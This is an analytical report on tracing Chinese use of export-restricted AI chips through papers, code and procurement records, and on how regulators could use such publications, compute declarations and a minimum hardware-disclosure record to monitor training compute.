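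TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The US Commerce Department announced a rule against this on 16 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the research firm of that name.

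### Papers that name restricted hardware

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, has been on the US blacklist since 1997. In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that at least 34 of the academy's papers from the past decade mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of these papers concerned maintaining nuclear stockpiles, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Journal also found in procurement documents that the academy had obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020.

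Most of this hardware was ordinary. The academy bought Intel's Xeon Gold processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards from Chinese resellers, some on shopping sites such as Taobao, according to TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban*. Its researchers also used the GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, according to The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023). The US restricted the buyer in this case, so a search for chip names such as "A100" could have missed the papers. They were significant because of their authors' affiliation and the subject of the research.

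In 2024, the Telegraph found four arXiv papers by researchers who had used H100s. One had a co-author at 4paradigm, an AI company on the US blacklist, and others had Chinese government funding. The papers often involved eight H100s or fewer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite U.S. sanctions, researchers in China can still access high-end Nvidia GPUs*. The export ban came before the H100 was on the market, as Tom's Hardware notes, so no legal Chinese stock could have existed. This contradicts Zuhair's suggestion, in *NVIDIA’s H100 AI GPUs Ends Up In The Hands of Chinese Researchers*, that the researchers might have used chips sold before the ban.

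Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, from December 2025, drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. One of the papers, published in November 2025, described training a model on four H200s to detect AI-generated images. Its authors came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Sun Yat-Sen, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Reuters also found a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s. Laboratory web pages may be worth searching too, since professors use good hardware to attract students.

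### Reading Tencent's code

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) tested whether code alone can reveal the use of restricted chips. They examined the training code for Hunyuan-Large, a language model Tencent released in November 2024, and ruled out one group of chips after another.

The code uses NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, so they excluded AMD. It also uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's older chips, including the V100, do not support. Finally, it enables a form of direct data transfer between GPUs that Nvidia offers only on data-centre chips, which excludes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. This left a few data-centre chips, including the A100, H100 and H20, and nothing in the code distinguished them.

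The "nccl" setting is only weak evidence against AMD chips, because PyTorch accepts it on those too, much as it accepts "cuda". The larger problem is that the remaining candidates differed greatly in legal status. Tencent stated in the model's documentation that it had used H20s, which were legal at the time, but the code alone would have fitted H100s just as well. Guessing the wrong chip would also distort any estimate of capacity. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, while Pilz and colleagues give it only a seventh of the H100's raw computing power.

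Explicit statements about hardware gave clearer results. Tencent's documentation for HunyuanDiT, an image generator from May 2024, names A100s. A paper on GameGen-X, a model that generates video games, reports eight H100s. The GameGen-X team had earlier attributed what seems to be the same project to Tencent.

| Search | Documents | Hits | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 2023 | Papers from the weapons academy over a decade | At least 34 papers | Includes consumer cards, total unknown |
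| Telegraph, 2024 | Papers on arXiv | 4 papers | Often eight H100s or fewer |
| Reuters, 2025 | Over 100 tenders and papers | One paper with a chip count, plus dozens of buyers or would-be buyers | Four H200s in the paper |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2024 | Code, documentation and papers for Tencent-linked models | 2 models with restricted chips | Eight H100s, and an unknown number of A100s |

These searches looked for examples, so the number of hits does not measure how often restricted chips are used. The drop from four papers in 2024 to one in 2025 does not mean that use of these chips fell.

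### Procurement records

Chinese public institutions publish tenders, which invite suppliers to bid, and notices of the contracts they award. Both often contain more detail about restricted chips than papers do. TechCentral's *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) reported that early searches found Chinese military bodies, state AI institutes and universities buying small batches of these chips. In research for the New York Times, the nonprofit research group C4ADS (2024) identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

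The largest collection comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them (about 14%) name a specific AI chip or similar processor. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. One record can cover a single chip or a whole cluster. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-server cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015.

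WireScreen describes the military as "acquiring" these chips, but many of the records don't establish that. The Wire China points out that the records do not show whether restricted chips ultimately reached the military. For instance, the supplier Sitonholy won a military contract for processors in 2022, but it is unclear whether it delivered them. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the idea that the military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The 474-server contract alone would involve more GPUs than that if each server had at least one, though the contract does not prove that the servers were delivered.

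C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts chips instead of records. It found that universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. One of its examples, from Shanghai Maritime University, was a tender that had not yet been awarded, so readers should check which entries are completed purchases.

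*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report from November 2026, covers 26 procurement and corporate records from that year, several of which give prices.

| Buyer | Date | Chips | Price in yuan | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 437,350 |
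| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | 1 H100 in a server | 355,000 | 355,000, including the server |

Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List since 2001. It paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice what Epoch AI assumes for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024. The premium could be a sign of scarcity, though the price may include taxes, installation and the reseller's margin.

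A week later, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both with known military ties, had done so within the past few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

### What tenders and papers each add

A contract notice usually gives the date, price, supplier and number of chips. The date can rule out the explanation that the institution bought the chips before a ban. The supplier's name gives investigators someone to question. Northwestern Polytechnical, for example, bought its H200s from a little-known company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Papers almost never include a price or a supplier, and they can appear many months after the experiments.

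Rental contracts can provide the running time that most papers leave out. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. If each contract covers one server running continuously, that is about 41,000 chip-hours per contract, at roughly 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour.

A tender shows only what a buyer wants, and some tenders fail. A tender from June 2025 for a computing centre in Urumqi called for more than 8,000 H200s. Counting it as 8,000 chips in China would far exceed every confirmed purchase in these searches. An award is better evidence, since Chinese law requires public purchasing agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the winner.

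Papers are better evidence of use than tenders. Researchers who report results from four H200s must have had access to working chips, unless the report is false. A paper also shows what the chips were used for, whereas a tender gives only the stated purpose, which may not involve AI. One military cyber unit required its A100-class servers to run a password-cracking program, and Northwestern Polytechnical rented at least 24 A100s for engineering simulations.

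Cont ​racts and papers are most useful together, as in the Wall Street Journal's investigation. If a university awards a contract for H100s in June and its researchers publish results from H100s the next spring, the contract suggests where the chips came from and the paper suggests that they arrived. The match is still uncertain at a large university, where the researchers may have used different H100s.

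### Whether a restricted chip means a broken rule

A Chinese paper that names an H100 shows that its authors had access to one, but not that anyone broke US export rules, because there are several legal ways to use a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China.

The authors may have bought the chip before it was restricted. This is a good explanation for an A100 and a possible one for an A800 or H800, but it doesn't work for an H100. Gregory C. Allen, an analyst of export controls, told the US Congress that the H100 had never been legally available in China and that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could not legally buy it either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in its May guidance that exporters need a licence to supply restricted chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

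The researchers may also have rented the hardware. Gupta and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that two blacklisted Chinese companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, used A100s through a cloud company. Renting from a data centre outside China was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. That rule covers large amounts of computing power, so renting about eight chips, as in a typical hit, may well remain legal. If the server was inside China, someone had to get the chips into the country, which may have broken export controls. The procurement records that Baptista reviewed contained little information about where the rented servers were, and papers seldom contain more.

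A paper may list a Chinese institution and a restricted chip even though the chip was never in China, because a co-author abroad ran the experiments on a university cluster in, say, California. A search should therefore treat papers with only Chinese affiliations separately.

Whether an H200 mentioned in a Chinese paper could have been bought under licence depends on the paper's date. The paper that Reuters found in 2025 appeared before the US began to approve sales, so a licensed purchase is very unlikely. An H200 in a 2027 paper could be one of the licensed chips that ByteDance and Tencent received, or one that they keep outside the mainland, as their licences require for most of their allowance. A mention of the chip will therefore be much weaker evidence of an unlicensed purchase than it was a year earlier.

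There are fewer innocent explanations when a blacklisted institution reports using export-controlled chips, since ordinary licences don't cover such institutions. Even then, the institution may have rented the chips or bought them from a Chinese reseller, and someone else may have illegally exported them years before. A paper that mentions the chips is a reason to investigate where they came from, but establishing that requires suppliers' records, serial numbers or customs data.

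### Dozens of chips, against a hundred thousand or more

The papers with known chip counts account for a few dozen chips at most, and C4ADS found 56 in half a year of contracts. According to The Wire China, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. The C4ADS total is 0.04% of that estimate.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has a larger estimate, of restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues put the power demand of xAI's Colossus cluster at 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about a million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power. The two estimates differ widely and may cover different periods and chips, but both are thousands of times larger than anything the searches have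 found.

Academic experiments use few chips everywhere, so the small numbers in the Telegraph's papers don't show that China had few H100s, although Tom's Hardware took them as a sign that it did. In 2025, the hardware in the median language paper with usable data had the capacity of four A100s. A country with a million H100s would still produce many papers in which only eight are used. The companies that could use thousands of smuggled chips have little reason to describe them in print.

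Publications are more useful for showing which chipmakers Chinese developers depend on. According to The Wire China, Epoch AI looked at 130 language models that came out in China from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had used Western chips to train more than 90% of them. Estimating this share doesn't require counting chips, but the estimate will be too high if developers name legal Nvidia chips more readily than Huawei chips, or too low if they hide smuggled chips.

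### Whether Chinese institutions have become more secretive

Chinese institutions have good reasons to disclose less. Pilz and colleagues report that announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to US sanctions, for instance against the manufacturer Sugon and several national supercomputing centres. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers.

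This had less effect on their dataset of AI supercomputers than might be expected. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. The Chinese systems in the dataset had 14% of the total performance that the market research firm IDC estimated for all of China in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These shares show no sign of a lasting fall after the first chip controls. They also found a plausible cluster for about two thirds of the largest Chinese training runs, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide.

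However, a system can stay in the dataset while its most sensitive details disappear. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, which a search for restricted chips needs, and Pilz and colleagues lack hardware information for Chinese systems more often than for others. The steady coverage is also misleading if IDC's total leaves out smuggled chips, because both figures then miss the same hardware. The comparison covers clusters, so it is only indirect evidence about papers.

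Individual cases also suggest concealment. The website for Tencent's GameGen-O disappeared, and the later GameGen-X paper, which reported using eight H100s, did not explicitly mention Tencent. This may have been deliberate, but companies also rename and drop projects for ordinary reasons. Allen raised the possibility that DeepSeek used H100s but reported only H800s, since admitting to H100s would have meant confessing to something illegal under US law. He posed this as a question about DeepSeek's incentives, and the published figures are consistent with either chip.

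Procurement records contain clearer signs of adaptation. WireScreen found military buyers making purchases look domestic by asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands. It also found them paying for computing time instead of hardware. C4ADS found restricted GPUs within large orders that covered many products. Yet public attention has evidently not ended open disclosure, even at institutions with reason to expect scrutiny. Northwestern Polytechnical published its H200 purchase on its website in October 2026, more than two years after the New York Times and others had drawn attention to such records. Tsinghua University also awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, according to WireScreen.

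Chen and colleagues' published data would allow a more direct test for papers. Researchers could compare how often papers with only Chinese affiliations named a chip before and after the Telegraph's 2024 report, using papers from other countries to account for the general rise in disclosure. They should also check whether authors began to write "eight GPUs" instead of "eight H100s", since the vaguer wording would omit the chip model without looking like an attempt to hide it.

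## How a monitoring body could use the signals

Some laws already let a regulator ask developers for compute figures rather than rely on what authors choose to publish, but these laws apply mainly to large models. For developers of smaller models, publications are often the only record. Publications can also help to check what large developers declare.

### What regulators can already demand

The EU has the strongest powers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk in *Article 51* of the AI Act, or of learning that a model will pass it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers notify the Commission after they have committed chips to the main training run but before the run starts. Training then typically takes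 two to six months, so the Commission could know about a model long before anyone publishes a paper on it.

The Commission can change the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because they expected the current one to cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*) that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

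The AI Act's *Annex XI* also requires developers of smaller general-purpose models to document the computation, training time and energy that went into a model. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice specifies who can see this information and in how much detail. The code took effect in July 2025, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The Commission's AI Office can request training compute to two significant figures and the number of chip-days for each chip model. National authorities can request only the order of magnitude of the compute and a range for the training time, such as one to three months. Companies that build products on the model are not given the compute or the training time.

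Authorities must keep these details confidential. Developers don't have to publish the form, although the code encourages them to consider it, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary, *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*. The code also exempts open-source models from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk, so the model card is still the best source for many open models.

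American rules provide less information about compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. They mainly cover safety plans and serious incidents, and a developer can comply without stating how much compute a model took. But a company that publishes a safety plan because SB 53 requires it reveals that it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold.

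The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these involves reporting chips or training compute. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

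| Measure | Compute threshold | Who receives compute figures |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission |
| EU model documentation | None for general-purpose models, but many open-source models are exempt | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Nobody |
| White House accord | None | Nobody |

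The public therefore gets no compute figures from any of these measures. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, describes a wider shift in which laws and voluntary commitments move disclosure out of public view. Confidential figures can help a regulator, but researchers and journalists can't check them.

### Which uses suit the data

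A monitoring body can rely on publications for tasks that need only a typical value, a chip's name or a single reliable statement, but not for tasks that need a complete record or evidence that no author would publish.

| Question | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What hardware can university researchers afford? | Yes | Academic groups publish most of their work, and many name their chips |
| Which types of chip do researchers use? | Yes | A name is enough, without a number or running time |
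| Which institutions should investigators look into? | Yes | One clear statement can justify an inquiry |
| Does a company's declaration match its publications? | Yes, where both exist | Two accounts of the same run should agree |
| Has anyone trained a large model in secret? | No | A developer hiding a run won't describe it in a paper |
| Which frontier lab has the most compute? | No | The labs publish too little, and a run uses only part of a fleet |
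| Has an institution broken the law? | No | A paper seldom reveals how its authors got their chips |

A science ministry planning a national computing centre could use the first kind of data to compare the capacity reported in university papers with that reported in industry papers in the same field. It could repeat the comparison each year to see whether the gap was growing. It should not treat the median reported capacity as a measure of need, because groups with too little hardware to run publishable experiments don't appear in the data. The data therefore probably understate the shortage.

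The spread of chip types is easier to follow among researchers than among large developers. Ríos and colleagues found only one notable Chinese lab, Zhipu AI, that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The press has widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Ascend too, but DeepSeek hasn't said so in its model cards or technical reports. Some of this information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, so a monitor that reads only English papers and model cards would underestimate how fast Huawei's chips are spreading.

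A regulator looking for secret training runs needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that score much better on benchmarks than expected from their declared compute, and protecting employees who report violations. Good training methods can also produce a high score, so a regulator can use the benchmark test only to decide where to ask questions.

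### Comparing a declaration with a publication

Suppose that a developer tells the AI Office that a model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, comfortably below the threshold. Its technical report, written for other engineers, mentions a 50-day training run on 8,192 H100s. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed

8,192 × 50 × 86,400 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The declared figure implies a utilization of 17%. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for large models, which would put the total between 7 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model could be above the threshold. The mismatch could have an innocent explanation, for instance that the chips also ran other jobs or that the 50 days include long interruptions. But the mismatch, which one sentence in a public document was enough to reveal, is a good reason for the AI Office to request the developer's usage logs.

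Erben and colleagues propose a similar check that doesn't depend on publications. Developers would submit one estimate based on hardware and another based on the model's size and data, and a gap of more than a factor of ten would count as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is too lenient near the threshold, because a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 9.5 × 10²⁴ and still be within a factor of ten. A much stricter limit would flag honest developers, since the two methods can differ by a factor of two even without mistakes. A gap of a factor of three or four might reasonably lead to questions, with penalties depending on what the logs contain.

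Older papers, model cards and talks make it harder for a dishonest developer to adjust both estimates to agree, because other people have copies that the developer can't revise to fit a later declaration.

Energy use could provide another check, as Erben and colleagues suggest, but only if it is metered. The AI Act lets developers who don't know a model's energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources they used. An estimate made that way will agree with the declared compute even if the declaration is false.

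### What other records add

Each type of record covers a different stage in a chip's life, from its sale to the experiment someone runs on it.

| Source | What it adds to publications | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales | The total number of chips, needed to calculate anyone's share | Most final users |
| Customs records | Chips entering a country | Smuggled chips, and resale after arrival |
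| Procurement records | Buyer, date, price and number | Most purchases by private companies |
| Data-centre permits, power supply and satellite images | Location and maximum size of a cluster | Tenants, and often the chip type |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented chips and for how long | Chips that developers own themselves |

Publications add the purpose of the computation, which the other sources rarely reveal.

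A monitor should use these records to narrow its estimate of a company's chip count instead of adding them up, because the same chip can appear in all of them. Suppose a company publishes a paper about a run on 16,000 chips, and the permit for its only known data centre allows 150 megawatts. The company must have had access to at least 16,000 chips, and at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at xAI's Colossus cluster, the site can power at most about 100,000. If a supplier's filing then mentions a delivery of 60,000, that figure is a plausible estimate within those limits. A paper describing a run on 120,000 chips would suggest a second site, a rental contract or an error in one of the records.

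Cloud companies have some of the most useful data, since they bill customers for the chips and hours used. Erben and colleagues note that these records can set an upper limit on the size of a training run without revealing anything about the model. But a determined developer could split a run between several cloud companies. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as with Google DeepMind and Google Cloud.

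The larger obstacle for the EU is legal, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and it would need help from other governments, above all the United States. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak performance above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud company for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers clear up a mismatch quickly, but it would do little to expose developers who chose not to request the data.

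### Screening 42,000 papers a month

A monitor could also use software to search every new paper for very large training runs, such as those using more than 1,000 chips. Suppose that 42,000 papers appear each month, about as many as arXiv received in October 2026, and that 0.1% of them describe such a run. The software finds 88% of these papers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

True flags: 42 × 0.88 ≈ 37

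False flags: 41,958 × 0.005 ≈ 210

Only 37 of the 247 flags (15%) are correct, even though the software handles 99.5% of ordinary papers correctly, because there are a thousand times as many papers as large runs. Many of the false flags would probably come from papers that mention a famous model's training run, since people cite the largest runs far more often than they carry them out.

If a person needs 15 minutes to check a flag, checking the month's flags takes about 62 hours, or a week and a half of one employee's time. Reading all 42,000 papers at the same pace would take 10,500 hours. The software is well worth using, as long as a person reads each flagged passage before anyone publishes the output or acts on it.

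The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 210 | 15% |
| Large runs are ten times rarer | 4 | 210 | 2% |
| Search only 14,000 papers on AI, which include all 42 large runs | 37 | 70 | 35% |
| Cut the rate of false flags to 0.05% | 37 | 21 | 64% |

Narrowing the search to AI papers is easy, but it could miss large models in fields such as weather forecasting or biology. A second language model could reduce false flags by rereading each flagged passage and checking whose chips it describes, though this adds little if both models misread the same kinds of sentences.

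The software also misses about five large runs a month. Reviewers would have trouble noticing, because they would have to read more than 8,000 unflagged papers to expect to find one. A better test is to add documents with known large runs to the search and count how many the software flags. This test would still not cover runs that no paper describes, because the 42 never included them.

### If authors stop naming their chips

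The most serious objection to monitoring publications is that authors may stop reporting their hardware once they know a government is reading. Naming a chip brings an author little benefit, so even a small risk of an awkward inquiry could discourage it. Similarly, developers used to disclose more about their training data, until competition and the risk of liability made them more secretive, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*.

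The loss would affect investigations more than statistics. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 papers name their chips, and 20 of these name a chip that the authors should not have. If those 20 groups start to write "eight GPUs" instead, the disclosure rate falls from 50% to 49%. Statistics on university hardware would hardly change, but investigators would lose all 20 leads. A monitor might not notice the drop, since the rate changes by more than that in an ordinary year.

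Conferences and model-hosting platforms could require authors to select the chip model from a list. Authors could then no longer give a vague answer, and would have to give a false one if they wanted to hide something. The conference checklists already in use are less specific. But even a legal duty is not enough if nobody enforces it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. By March 2026, only four had done so, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab shows* (2026). The Commission's power to enforce the duty was not due to begin until that August, so large developers may behave differently once they can be fined.

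Confidential reporting would suit companies that mainly want to keep information from their rivals, and the EU's documentation form already works this way. It would be much less useful for authors who fear the authorities. A Chinese laboratory with smuggled H100s, for example, has no reason to tell a Western regulator about them, even in confidence. Confidential reporting would also reduce the public's access to compute figures, which is already poor.

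Spot audits would make false answers riskier. An auditor could compare a sample of reports with the cluster's job logs or the cloud company's invoices. If 200 randomly chosen reports all turned out to be correct, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all reports were false. But random sampling is a poor way to catch a single false report. If the auditor checks 5% of reports, a company that lies about its largest run has a 95% chance of not being caught. Auditors should therefore check every report of a run above a certain size and a random sample of the others.

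Only some bodies could carry out such audits. A conference can ask authors for documents but can't inspect a company's servers. No American or European regulator can send auditors to a Chinese university. The auditors that the six companies are hiring under the White House accord might be able to compare compute records with declarations, but only if the companies or a later law added this to the auditors' work.

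Separating statistics from enforcement would also help. Researchers would have less reason to hide which chips they used from an agency that published only totals by field and country and never passed on individual records. The protection would be incomplete, because papers are public and an enforcement agency could search them itself. It would be much stronger for details that authors submit on a separate form, such as chip-hours or the cloud company's name, which most papers leave out anyway.

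### A minimum disclosure record

Five fields would fix most of the problems that arise when software reads hardware statements. The example describes a 14-day run on 64 chips.

| Field | Example | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model, including version | Nvidia A100 SXM, 80 GB | Nobody can look up the speed |
| Largest number of chips in use at once | 64 | Capacity may be far too low |
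| Chip-hours, for the final run and for the whole project | 21,504 and 60,000 | Compute is unknown, and failed runs disappear |
| Number format | bfloat16 | The peak speed may be wrong by a factor of two or more |
| Owner of the hardware | National supercomputing centre | A monitor may credit the chips to the authors' university |

At 40% utilization, the final run took about 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Readers couldn't calculate this from the usual "we trained on 64 A100s", which doesn't include how long the run lasted.

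The EU form covers part of this record. It has fields for the number of days and the chip-days for each chip model, and dividing the second by the first gives the average number of chips. It has no field for the number format or the owner. The form's sample entries are 400,000 A100-days, 200,000 H100-days and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They were probably never meant to describe one model, but they show why the format matters. If a developer submitted them together, the chips' combined 16-bit peak would allow at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so utilization would be 86%, which is implausibly high. If the H100s had used an 8-bit format, in which they are twice as fast, utilization would be an ordinary 53%. Without knowing the format, the AI Office couldn't tell a false declaration from a normal one.

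The record would take most authors little time to fill in. The software that assigns jobs on a university cluster usually logs the chips and hours already, and cloud customers get the same information on their invoices. At ten minutes per paper, 10,000 papers a month would take about 1,700 hours in total. Groups that work on several clusters, or on a desktop computer, would need longer and might have to estimate. It would be better to accept approximate numbers from them than to have them leave the field empty.

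Disclosing hardware could also benefit science. Ríos and colleagues want it in standard release documentation partly because the same model can behave differently on different systems. They cite an Epoch AI test in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored between roughly 0% and 85% on the same difficult science questions, depending on which company ran it. But the companies differed in more than hardware, and the test concerned inference, which the five fields don't cover. The result therefore supports adding an inference field more than it supports the training record itself.

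The security risk is manageable because the record contains no address, network layout or power supply details. A large chip count and the owner's name could still identify a site if the owner has only one cluster of that size. For the biggest runs, the owner's name could go only to the regulator.

Competition is harder to deal with, because publishing exact chip-hours would help a frontier lab's rivals. One compromise is to give different recipients different levels of detail, as the EU form does. Universities and small companies could publish the full record, while frontier labs would give exact figures to the regulator and publish only the order of magnitude, perhaps followed by the full record after two years.

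Orders of magnitude are too coarse for measuring concentration. Two labs that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall in the same order of magnitude, and a reader who assumed equal shares would calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.81. The regulator could calculate the index from the exact figures and publish only the result. With so few labs, each could combine the index with its own figures to narrow down its rivals' compute, so the regulator would have to round the index or publish it late.
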